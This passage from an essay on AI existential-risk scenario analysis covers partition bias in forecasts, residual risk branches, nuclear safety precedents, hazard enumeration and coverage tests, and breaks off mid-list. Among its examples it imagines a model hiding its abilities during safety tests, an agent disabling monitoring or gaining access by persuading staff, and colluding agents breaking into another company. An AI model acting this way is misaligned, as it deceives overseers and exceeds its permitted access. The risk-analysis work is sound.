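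A chain of yes/no questions pulls each answer towards 50%, which would explain the middling probabilities that Yudkowsky complains of. Someone who believes each of six premises with 90% confidence should end up at 53% for all six together. With the same w of 0.7, she would say 78% each time and end up at 23%. For someone who believes each premise at 30%, the pull raises the total, but only from 0.07% to 0.2%. So a format like Carlsmith's could make pessimists and optimists look closer together than they are.

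If the formula is roughly right, it also suggests a correction. The pull adds the same 15 points to the answer to any yes/no question, so subtracting one answer from another removes them. A forecaster who believes in a 10% chance of takeover and a 5% chance of a separate, mutually exclusive pandemic would give 25.5% to "one or the other" and 18.5% to the pandemic alone. The difference is 7%, which is 0.7 times her belief in takeover. If the analyst does the same for every branch of an exhaustive tree and scales the results to total 100%, the figure for takeover returns to 10%. *Interior Additivity* proposes a simple method based on a property of this kind and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. Real answers would be much noisier than these, and subtracting one from another makes the noise worse.

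### A mixed replication

Partition dependence was first reported when psychologists often relied on small samples, so it is important to test whether the effect holds in a larger one. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003, with samples of 42 to 144 people. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online and registered their plan, including the standard for a successful replication, before collecting the data.

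In each study, one group got wording that suggests two possibilities ("will it happen or not?") and the other got wording that suggests several ("which of these will happen?").

| Task | Original result: two possibilities | Original result: several possibilities | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging events with little or no knowledge | 19% of answers matched the equal share of the longer list | 49% matched it | Effect found for two of the three questions |
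| Judging an event that covers more than half of the list | Mean of 61% | Mean of 72% | Effect found |
| Judging a job applicant's chances after reading part of a reference | Median of 40% | Median of 23% | Effect found |
| Choosing whether to take a risky bet | 23% took it | 11% took it | No consistent effect |

In the second task, the event covers most of the list, so its equal share is above one half and a longer list should raise the answer. The answers did rise, which rules out the simpler explanation that a longer list lowers every answer.

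Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. The failure to replicate the bet result matters most for policy, because the bet was the only task where people had to act on their beliefs. The original bet result was already weak. It came from 144 people and barely passed a one-tailed test, while Ding and Feldman calculated that properly testing an effect of that size would take 508. So there is decent evidence that layout changes the numbers people state, but little evidence that it changes what they do. The effect on stated numbers is still a problem for a funder who multiplies stated probabilities by costs.

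### When experts imagine too much

Adding branches until nothing important is missing can cause problems, even though the car experiment seems to support it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, famous for his long study of political experts' forecasts, showed this in work that the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Mind Wide Open*. Consultants often promise to cure overconfidence by having clients imagine a wide range of futures, so Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

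Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. Tetlock's explanation is that each story becomes vivid as it gains detail, until "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory would predict much the same.

Accuracy fell too, because the experts had raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. An invented example in which Canada stays united shows how this happens and why dividing every probability by 1.58 is a poor correction. The example uses the *Brier score*, which here means the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and what happened, so lower is better.

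| | Canada stays united | Quebec alone leaves | Canada breaks into several states | Anything else | Total | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.12 |
| After the exercise | 79% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 158% | 0.25 |
| After, scaled to 100% | 50% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 17% | 100% | 0.33 |

Scaling makes the total respectable, but it leaves the forecast closer to equal shares than it was at the start. The expert would have done better to throw away the new numbers and keep the old ones. (If something improbable had happened instead, the flatter forecast would have looked wise.)

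Tetlock calls people who forecast from one big theory *hedgehogs* and those who draw on many ideas *foxes*. Foxes are generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise, foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs were less affected because they stubbornly dismissed the odd scenarios. Many people who write AI scenarios would probably like to see themselves as foxes with special knowledge of the topic, and if they are right, they may be especially prone to this error.

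### Training that helped

Scenario work doesn't always make judgments worse. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested training during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. If untrained forecasters scored 0.20, for example, trained ones would score about 0.18 or 0.19. The gain is small, but *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes that summarises the project, calls it a rare exception in a field with little evidence that people can be trained out of their biases.

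According to *Better forecasting*, forecasters improved by around 10% whether they were trained in probabilistic reasoning, such as checking how often similar events had happened before, or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught them to examine their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. That last rule may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Tetlock's in Canada.

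Imagining futures may be harmless, or even useful, if people have to take the probability for each new one from the others. The two studies don't establish this, because they differed in their participants and questions as well as in the rule, and the effect of the training can't be traced to any one part of the package. The tournaments also asked about political events that would soon either happen or not, so forecasters could learn when they were wrong, whereas a forecaster who overestimates the chance of an AI takeover by 2060 gets no such early correction.

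### The 2021 survey of AI researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), mentioned earlier as the source of some of Martin's misuse scenarios, is the closest work to this research within the AI field. It reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so their answers for the six options had to total 100%. The survey was done before ChatGPT was released and before many of today's researchers joined the field, so it is not a guide to current opinion.

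Three of the six options were takeover scenarios. One was Bostrom's single hostile superintelligence, and the other two were Christiano's stories about many AI systems. A respondent with no opinion who gave each option equal probability would have put half the total on takeover.

| Options | Equal share | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three takeover scenarios together | 50% | 49% |
| War and misuse together | 33% | 26% |
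| Other scenarios | 17% | 25% |

The match in the first row is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the layout produced the answers, because averages close to one sixth can also come from strong opinions that cancel out. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every named scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The typical distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. It would have been zero if everyone had given equal shares, and about 28 if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The real answers fell between these extremes, where a pull towards equal shares and ordinary disagreement look the same.

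"Other scenarios" got more than an equal share, contrary to what the car experiment might suggest. The researchers may have known the list was incomplete, since most of the named scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. If so, the list's credibility would have influenced them less than an official-looking diagram of a car influences the people who see it. But some respondents who explained their answer described variations on the named takeover scenarios, so the 25% includes cases that arguably belonged under those scenarios.

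Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge that the scenarios weren't clearly mutually exclusive, and they advise readers to interpret the results cautiously. Their definition of the root was also unclear. It covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so.

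Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. They may have found it less convincing. But they were dividing a fixed 100% among the scenarios, so as people described new ones, the old one had to lose some of its share even if nobody doubted it more than before. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett mention this possibility.

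*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people tend to worry slightly more about scenarios from their own field. People in government and policy gave more probability to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to failures of optimisation, with differences on the order of 10% versus 15%. The availability heuristic would explain this, since people remember what they work on, but so would people choosing to work on what worries them.

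### What carries over to AI experts

Expertise reduces the problem but has never eliminated it. The mechanics did better than the students but still made only half the adjustment they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern for pruned fault trees: knowledgeable people were less biased than others but did not adjust completely. Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal shares weakens as people learn more about the subject. They also found this pull among top experts in decision analysis, so knowing how to build a tree evidently does not prevent the bias.

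It is harder to say what counts as relevant knowledge when the subject is AI risk. A mechanic has found out why hundreds of cars wouldn't start, but no AI researcher has seen an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster estimating the chance of one is closer to the people guessing next week's hottest day than to the mechanic. Skill at building AI systems may not help much either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. When these experts are given a list of scenarios, it may supply most of the scenarios they have ever considered.

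Large surveys still use fixed lists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The experts rated each risk instead of dividing a fixed total, which avoids one source of bias. But support theory predicts inflated numbers in this format, because each item gets separate attention. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If either all of them happened or none did, the figure would be 10%. The ratings are consistent with either total. Asking the same experts directly for the chance of any catastrophe would show whether they believe what their separate answers imply.

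High ratings aren't necessarily inflated, though. Catastrophic outcomes included financial losses of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that.

None of these studies gave AI researchers two layouts of the same question, though the experiment would be easy to run. Half of the researchers would get the six options from 2021, and half would get four (takeover, war, misuse and other). Splitting the probability equally among the options would put 50% on takeover in the first version and 25% in the second. If researchers gave this equal split 30% of the weight, as in the invented forecaster's case, the two groups' average answers for takeover would differ by 7.5 points. A survey the size of the 2021 one would probably be too small to detect this difference. If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points, the averages of two groups of 37 or 38 people would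 differ by around 6 points through chance alone. The test would therefore need several hundred researchers, or each person would have to answer both versions some weeks apart.

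## Finding the scenarios that are missing

Asking AI researchers two versions of the same question would show how much the layout affects their estimates, but it would not reveal scenarios that nobody has listed. The experiments with pruned fault trees showed that people are slow to notice such gaps. Anyone who builds a typology or tree therefore needs deliberate ways to look for missing scenarios, and some idea of how many remain when they stop looking.

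### Putting a number on "everything else"

The easiest precaution is a residual branch, such as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios. They pointed out that analysts estimating its probability always have one piece of evidence, which is that no accident in the category has happened yet. If one had, analysts would have listed it under its own name.

They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how much weight to give this. If unlisted accidents happen at an average rate of φ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−φT). Suppose the world's reactors have run for 500 reactor-years in total. At a rate of 0.6% per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no unlisted accident in that time would be only 5%, so the true rate is probably lower.

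Experience alone can't show that unlisted accidents are much rarer. The press release for the Reactor Safety Study, which NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) quoted to Congress, mentioned accidents with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. Showing with the same confidence that unlisted accidents are that rare would take about three million reactor-years without one.

Another problem with the argument is that analysts add each surprise to the list as soon as it happens, so "other" never contains anything that has already occurred. If three accidents, each of a kind nobody had foreseen, happened during those 500 reactor-years, all three would now be on the list and "other" would still have no recorded accidents. A better guide is how often analysts have had to add to the list, which in this example is three times in 500 reactor-years, or 0.6% per reactor-year.

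For AI, a clean record is even weaker evidence. Ten years without an AI-caused existential catastrophe would show, at the same level of confidence, only that the annual chance is below about 26%. The systems also change every few months, so the early years are a poor guide to the later ones. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, analysts can only ever observe a clean record, because none would survive the event.

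### Lessons from the nuclear industry

In 1977 the NRC set up a group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the Reactor Safety Study. The group wrote in its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. A tree that splits on a statement and its negation covers every case, but a reactor engineer has to name the actual paths to an accident, and nobody can prove that such a list is complete. The reviewers thought analysts should instead aim to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

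The study hadn't convinced them of this. They doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the overall risk. They were certain that it understated its margins of error, but they couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The study might have missed some scenarios, which would make its probabilities too low. But it had also used cautious regulatory assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make them too high.

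The nuclear debate therefore never settled how much the omissions mattered. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the view of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. It concludes that the study's figures were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. By contrast, Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience.

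In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. According to the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It still let its staff use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences where the data were good enough. This distinction was sensible because an accident that analysts overlook in two similar designs makes both risk totals too low, but may not change which design is safer.

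Jackson and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for AI. They report that many current models of AI risk may in effect give only a lower bound, because the chosen scenarios capture only part of the danger. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. They also find no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and note that coverage remains partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attacks.

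Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when water stopped flowing to the steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

Most of what happened at Three Mile Island was already on the list. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant, human error and disturbances of this kind as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators gave them enough priority. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the trees lacked branches, and much better evidence that people can neglect a danger after publishing it.

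Garrick, who had proposed the "other" category with Kaplan, came to a similar view of incompleteness in general. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called it the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He argued that analysts know how to make more complete assessments but often don't because regulations don't require them, not because they lack imagination. He wanted assessments to include, among other things, sabotage, failures at several reactors at once, and the ways people might recover from an accident. Scenario trees for AI risk often leave out recovery too.

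### Why most evidence can't update "something else"

Kaplan and Garrick could apply Bayes' theorem to the residual category because the chance of seeing no accidents depends only on how often accidents happen, whatever their cause. Most evidence about AI can't be applied to a residual category this way. To update a branch, an analyst has to say how probable the evidence would be if that branch were true. She can do this for a takeover but not for "something else", because the probability depends on which unlisted scenario occurs.

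Suppose a company discovers that its new model hides its abilities during safety tests, and the analyst thinks this discovery is twice as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in the other worlds she has described. The last two columns show her updated probabilities if she assumes that the discovery has a 10% or a 90% chance under "something else".

| Branch | Before | Chance of the discovery in that branch | After, assuming 10% | After, assuming 90% |
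|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 60% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 30% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Something else | 2% | ? | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 30% | 86.8% | 82.6% |

The residual branch either shrinks by two thirds or nearly triples, so the total risk of catastrophe is either 13.2% or 17.4%. She can't tell which is right from what she knows. The discovery should worry her more if the unlisted scenarios mostly involve deceptive AI systems, but it should hardly matter if they mostly involve slow social decline.

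Takeover ends up a little over three times as likely as a pandemic in both columns, because the unknown figure cancels out when we compare named branches. A reasonable default is therefore to update the named branches against one another and leave the residual at 2% until some evidence bears on it directly. The clearest such evidence is an event that fits none of the named branches, since it shows that the list was incomplete.

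### Checking a typology against a tree

A tree and a typology have different weaknesses, so an analyst who has both can use each to check the other. She lists the types in rows and the tree's leaves in columns, then marks where each type belongs. Every row and every column should have at least one mark.

Suppose the root of her tree is "human extinction in which AI plays a part". The tree branches on whether anyone, human or AI, intended to kill everybody, and on whether most of the deaths happened within a single year. Her typology has five of the types described earlier.

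| Type | Intended, within a year | Intended, slower | Unintended, within a year | Unintended, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Engineered pandemic | ✓ | | | |
| War | | | ✓ | |
| Production Web | | | | ✓ |
| Totalitarianism | | | | |

Totalitarianism has no leaf because people survive it. If the analyst cares about every kind of existential catastrophe, she has to broaden the root, since further splitting below it can't add an outcome that the root excludes. Otherwise, she should say that she is leaving permanent dictatorship out on purpose.

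The empty column is a leaf of the tree with no scenario, so she now has to ask what a slow, deliberate extinction would look like. She might not have considered this case without the table. One possibility is an AI system that already runs the economy and, over several generations, stops people from having children. If she decides that this is too unlikely to spend time on, she can write down that judgement so that others can dispute it.

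Brain-in-a-box has two ticks because the story leaves open why people die. The system might intend to kill them, or it might destroy what they live on while pursuing something else. The analyst can split the type in two, or keep it whole and divide its probability between the two leaves.

One story per leaf is a low standard, though. "Unintended, within a year" has two, but neither describes an accident in an automated laboratory, which also belongs under that leaf. The table only shows where the typology and the tree disagree, so it can't reveal a scenario that is missing from the typology and has no question of its own in the tree. Such an omission is especially likely if the same person built both.

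### Comparing lists from different people

The obvious way to find missing scenarios is to check other people's lists. The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, whose March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. It groups them into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

According to *The AI risk repository*, the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Coverage ranges from 1 to 20, so even the broadest framework misses four. More than three quarters of the documents discuss the safety and failures of AI systems in some form, but only 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% the welfare of AI systems.

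These figures give a rough idea of how many lists are enough. If each framework covered a random third of the subdomains, the chance that ten frameworks all missed a particular subdomain would be less than 2%, so ten are probably enough to find the commonly covered risks. But the chance that ten frameworks chosen at random all miss interactions between AI systems is nearly half, and for the welfare of AI systems it is about three quarters. Reading more lists therefore soon stops adding new common risks, while finding the rare ones can take many more.

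A risk that appears in few frameworks may still be likely or severe. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, and a risk may be missing from most frameworks only because it is new.

The repository also has gaps. Its compilers built the 24 subdomains by adapting an existing classification until it fitted the entries they had collected, so the subdomains can't reveal a risk that none of the documents mentions. They also left out works in languages other than English and documents about a single kind of risk. These exclusions are understandable, since the project found more than 17,000 records, but someone looking for missing scenarios would want to read a paper devoted to one unusual scenario. She should use the 24 subdomains as a checklist for her own structure and then search for scenarios outside them.

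### Role-play and hazard enumeration

Comparing lists finds only scenarios that somebody has already written down. Finding new ones requires a method that takes people away from familiar stories. Koessler and Schuett describe scenario analysis, in which the analyst reasons forward from the present, and the fishbone method, in which the analyst starts from a disaster and repeatedly asks "why?" or "how might that occur?". They advise companies not to rely on a single technique.

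In a role-play, several people reason forward together. One might play an AI company, another its main rival, and others a government, a regulator and the AI system itself. Suppose the regulator bans a new model, the company starts moving its data centres abroad, and the government takes it over to keep it in the country. The result is a state-owned developer that has escaped its regulator. No player planned this, but each move made sense to the player who made it. A single author is more likely to make the characters do whatever suits the plot.

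After the game, the analyst traces the outcome through her tree. If the outcome has no clear place there, the tree has a flaw. This doesn't mean the outcome is likely, because the organiser decides which moves succeed and players take risks in a game that they wouldn't take at work. If four of the players are AI researchers, a diplomat or a hospital manager will probably add more than a fifth researcher, because the researchers have all read the same stories.

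Another approach starts from the AI system and asks what it could do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, say plainly that nobody can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. They instead sample the possibilities systematically, using four categories that cover where a danger comes from and where it ends up:

- *Capabilities*: what the system can do, such as planning
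- *Domain knowledge*: what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or human psychology
- *Affordances*: the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as access to other software
- *Impact domains*: where the harm occurs, whether to individuals, society or the biosphere

Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad coverage of the upper levels only. The individual hazards they list are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are assessing. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap because they care more about finding a hazard than about assigning it to a single category.

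The assessor then uses three exercises to identify hazards. In *bottleneck analysis*, she takes one aspect at a time and imagines it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. If the system is an AI agent that maintains a company's software, she might ask what it could do with access to every customer's network but no more intelligence than it has now. She would then return its access to normal and ask what it could do if it were extremely good at persuading people.

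*Competence-incompetence analysis* distinguishes harm an agent causes by succeeding at its task from harm it causes by failing. An agent asked to cut costs might do so by switching off a monitoring system that nobody told it to keep. Or it might misunderstand an instruction and delete the backups. The most worrying cases combine the two, as when a system plans very well but has little grasp of the side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and point out that ordinary tests are better at catching incompetence.

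*Aspect interaction analysis* looks at combinations of aspects. Wide network access and great persuasiveness may not be alarming on their own in the maintenance agent, but an agent with both could talk employees into giving it still more access.

This procedure can uncover dangers that someone who starts from a list of catastrophes would miss, because the assessor has to consider each aspect even if it isn't part of a well-known scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that broad coverage leaves less time for each path, and say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That preference is reasonable while the analyst is still searching, but once she has found a serious hazard, she will need a more detailed method to estimate it.

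### Estimating how much is still missing

A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help an analyst decide when to stop searching for missing scenarios. Suppose five analysts independently list eight scenarios each, for a total of 40 mentions.

| Number of analysts who mention the scenario | Scenarios | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
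| Total | 19 | 40 |

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next mention is new is the number of scenarios mentioned once, divided by the number of mentions:

P(next mention is new) ≈ 10 / 40 = 25%

To see why, suppose that any one of the 40 mentions had come last. It would have added a new scenario only if nobody else had mentioned the same one, which is true of ten of the 40. The next mention should therefore have about a one in four chance of being new. If a sixth analyst listed eight scenarios, about two would be new, so it would be worth asking her.

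The estimate is rough because it is based on so few mentions. The typical error is about ten percentage points under a standard approximation, so the true figure could easily be 15% or 35%.

Copying distorts the estimate more. Suppose a sixth analyst reads the five lists and, to be thorough, repeats the ten scenarios that only one person had mentioned. There are now 50 mentions and no scenario that occurs only once, so the estimate falls from 25% to zero, even though the list is no more complete than before. The formula treats each repetition as a sign that the analysts are running out of scenarios, but a repetition is only evidence of that if the analyst thought of the scenario independently.

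The formula therefore needs a lot of care when applied to published work, because scenario writers read and cite one another, and the official sets described earlier even shared advisers. A low Good-Turing estimate for the AI literature could mean that it covers the subject well, or that its writers have all drawn on the same sources, such as Bostrom. Analysts who want to use the method should collect each person's list separately, before the contributors discuss the subject or see an existing typology.

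Inconsistent names cause the opposite error. *The AI risk repository* warns that people use different names for the same risk and the same name for different ones. If four of the ten rare scenarios were really two scenarios under two names each, only six would occur once, and the estimate would fall to 15%. Somebody has to merge the duplicates before calculating the estimate, and how strictly they do it will affect the result.

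Even a perfect estimate would measure how likely the next mention is to be new, not how dangerous the missing scenarios are. A 25% chance of a new mention doesn't mean that a quarter of the risk of catastrophe belongs in the residual branch, because the missing scenarios might all be far-fetched, or one of them might be worse than everything on the list. The estimate also applies only to analysts like the first five. If a scenario depends on a fact about viruses that only virologists know, and none of the five is a virologist, asking a hundred more people like them won't reveal it.

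New scenarios are evidence about how large the residual branch should be. A new scenario's probability should normally come out of "something else", because that branch already included it. If an analyst gives the branch 2% and then finds three separate scenarios that she puts at 1% each, her original 2% was too low.

### Testing a structure against real events

Real events are a harder test than any of these exercises, because nobody designed them to fit a structure. No existential catastrophe has happened, but smaller incidents can show whether the questions in a tree have clear answers.

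Nuclear regulators have done this on a large scale with *precursors*, events that could have led to a severe accident if more had gone wrong. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, an NRC study published in 1982 screened 19,400 reports of events at reactors between 1969 and 1979. It selected 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant second. The Reactor Safety Study had treated fires as a negligible cause and the Lewis group had not, so the record supported the Lewis group on fires.

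Records of AI incidents are poorer. Jackson and colleagues note that developers may report selectively, that many entries omit the abilities the AI system showed, and that it is often hard to separate the system's contribution from that of people. Until the records improve, an analyst can also test her tree on invented incidents.

Suppose several hundred AI agents from one developer are meant to work separately during a security test, but they start communicating and together break into another company's computers.

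A break-in like this would not be an existential catastrophe, so none of the trees discussed here covers it. But a similar event on a far larger scale would need a place in them. Placing it on the doom map would mean deciding whether most of the danger came from a single AI, which depends on what counts as a single AI.

| What counts as one AI | How many AIs took part |
|---|---|
| One set of weights | One, if all the agents ran on the same model |
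| One running copy | Hundreds |
| One group with a shared aim | One or several, depending on how closely the agents cooperated |
| Everything that one developer runs | One |

All four readings are defensible, and the choice affects the numbers people report. Suppose two analysts both give a 5% chance to a catastrophe caused by a lone superintelligence, 4% to one caused by many cooperating copies of a model, and 3% to one caused by systems from rival developers. If the first analyst counts the copies as one AI, she reports 9% for a single AI and 3% for several. If the second counts them separately, he reports 5% and 7%. Both totals are 12%, but a reader who compared their trees would think they disagreed about the main source of danger.

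The tree still covers every case, so the exercise has exposed a badly defined question rather than a missing branch. The simplest fix is to give copies of one model their own leaf. This would also be useful in practice, because such a group has features of both neighbouring leaves. The copies may share a flaw, as parts of a single system would, but they can also fail by influencing one another, which people would miss if they studied one copy in isolation.

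The invented break-in also falls into two areas that the repository's documents cover thinly. It involves interactions between AI systems, and it happens during a test, before deployment. Only 13% of the repository's classified risks arise before deployment, so an analyst who built her list from those documents could easily miss a case like this.

### A scenario can be accurate and still leave things out

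Testing a structure against events can mean two different things, and the well-known scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the difference. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published it in 2025 as a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, with one ending in which a race continues and another in which the leading developer slows down. They later graded its predictions for 2025 against what had happened, and they deserve credit for this because few scenario writers do it.

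A grade of this kind measures accuracy. The grader starts with the predictions and checks each against events. To measure coverage, she would start with the events and look for a place for each in the structure. The two scores can be very different. Suppose a scenario made 20 predictions for a year and 18 came true. A panel that hadn't read it then named the ten most important developments in AI that year, and the scenario had a place for only four. It would score 90% for accuracy and 40% for coverage.

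A perfect grade for 2025 would not show that the two endings of *AI 2027* are the only ones possible. Both branch from the same story, and in both a leading American company builds superintelligence. A future in which progress stalls, or a Chinese company builds superintelligence first, could begin with exactly the same 2025. A poor grade would not show that a scenario was missing, either. If everything in the story happened three years late, most of the dates would be wrong, but a tree that branched only on whether superintelligence arrived by 2050 would put the story and the real events in the same leaf.

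An exhaustive tree has the opposite problem. It covers everything that could happen, so its coverage is perfect every year, and without probabilities it makes no prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A better test is to record which leaves have a story written for them before the year begins, and then count how many important events fall in the others.

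## Choosing a structure for the decision at hand

A gap in a set of scenarios can ruin an analysis or make no difference, depending on how the results will be used.

| Task | What the structure needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a plan | A few futures that differ in ways that affect the plan | Probabilities and complete coverage |
| Keeping total risk below a limit | Branches that cover every case, with a number for the residual branch | Vivid stories |
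| Finding where two people disagree | Splits that both people understand in the same way | Coverage of subjects that don't divide them |

### Testing a plan against different futures

Convergence Analysis quotes an early example from Anthropic. In 2023, the company described what two kinds of research would contribute at each of three levels of difficulty for making advanced AI safe.

| Difficulty of AI safety | Better techniques for making AI safe | Better ways of telling how safe AI is |
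|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate | May be what averts a catastrophe | Are essential for keeping the risk low |
| Pessimistic | By failing, indicate that the problem can't be solved | Convince other people of this |

Both kinds of research are useful in every row, so Anthropic could justify funding both without estimating how likely each row was. To divide a budget between them, it would have needed at least rough probabilities.

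The test was also fairly easy, because neither kind of research failed it. In the pessimistic row, proof that AI can't be made safe helps only if people then stop building it. Adding a second dimension, whether rival companies would respond to such proof, would have revealed a future in which the plan fails. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios could serve the same purpose, since they differ in who builds the most advanced AI and whether governments cooperate.

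The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) starts from three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and an "autonomous power" that may escape human control. It recommends policies that should hold up across a range of futures, such as better testing and more technical expertise in government, but examines global risks largely through the second and third views. A finance minister would also want to know how much of the money spent on these policies would be wasted if AI turned out to be a mirage.

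Plans can also be tested against good futures. Convergence Analysis recommends *theories of victory*, which describe how humanity might avoid an existential catastrophe, because a plan to reach one outcome is easier to design than a plan to avoid many. Some of these theories, such as strong international regulation, guide action in many scenarios, while others apply only if the technical problem turns out to be easy.

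### Keeping total risk below a limit

Suppose a regulator will allow a model only if its total chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1%. The company estimates 0.3% each for cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which adds up to 0.9%. If it also assigns 0.2% to causes it hasn't named, the sum is 1.1%, and it can no longer show that the model is within the limit.

Overlaps are less of a problem than gaps here, because double counting makes this check too strict, while a gap makes it too lenient. An analyst checking a limit should therefore look for gaps first. To estimate the total itself rather than a ceiling on it, she also has to remove the overlaps.

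The limit on risk must also state the time period it covers because, as Convergence Analysis points out, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe every year comes to about 63% over a century.

### Finding where people disagree

Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated existential risks for months. They exchanged millions of words, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. The organisers said they still didn't know why the two groups had persuaded each other so little.

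Suppose two officials disagree about whether a company should be allowed to publish a model's weights, because they have different estimates of the chance that someone will use the model to make a pathogen. If both officials break their estimates into the same parts, they can often find where they disagree, which they can't do by comparing only the totals.

| Question | First official | Second official |
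|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice make a dangerous pathogen? | 60% | 60% |
| If so, does a group seriously try within five years? | 20% | 15% |
| If a group tries, does it get past the firms that make DNA to order? | 50% | 5% |
| All three | 6% | 0.45% |

The totals differ by a factor of 13, and the officials' different answers to the question about DNA firms account for a factor of ten. The officials can now look for evidence on how well those firms screen their orders. Their table leaves out most dangers from AI, but that doesn't matter unless they also disagree about one of those dangers.

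Two officials comparing their percentages have to mean the same thing by each question. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. If one official is imagining a terrorist and the other a runaway AI system, the comparison will only confuse them.

### The EU's list of risks

An official list of risks affects what companies test for, even if it doesn't claim to be complete. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be only 5 to 15 such companies. The Code names four "specified systemic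 risks", which every one of them has to assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier or worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale.
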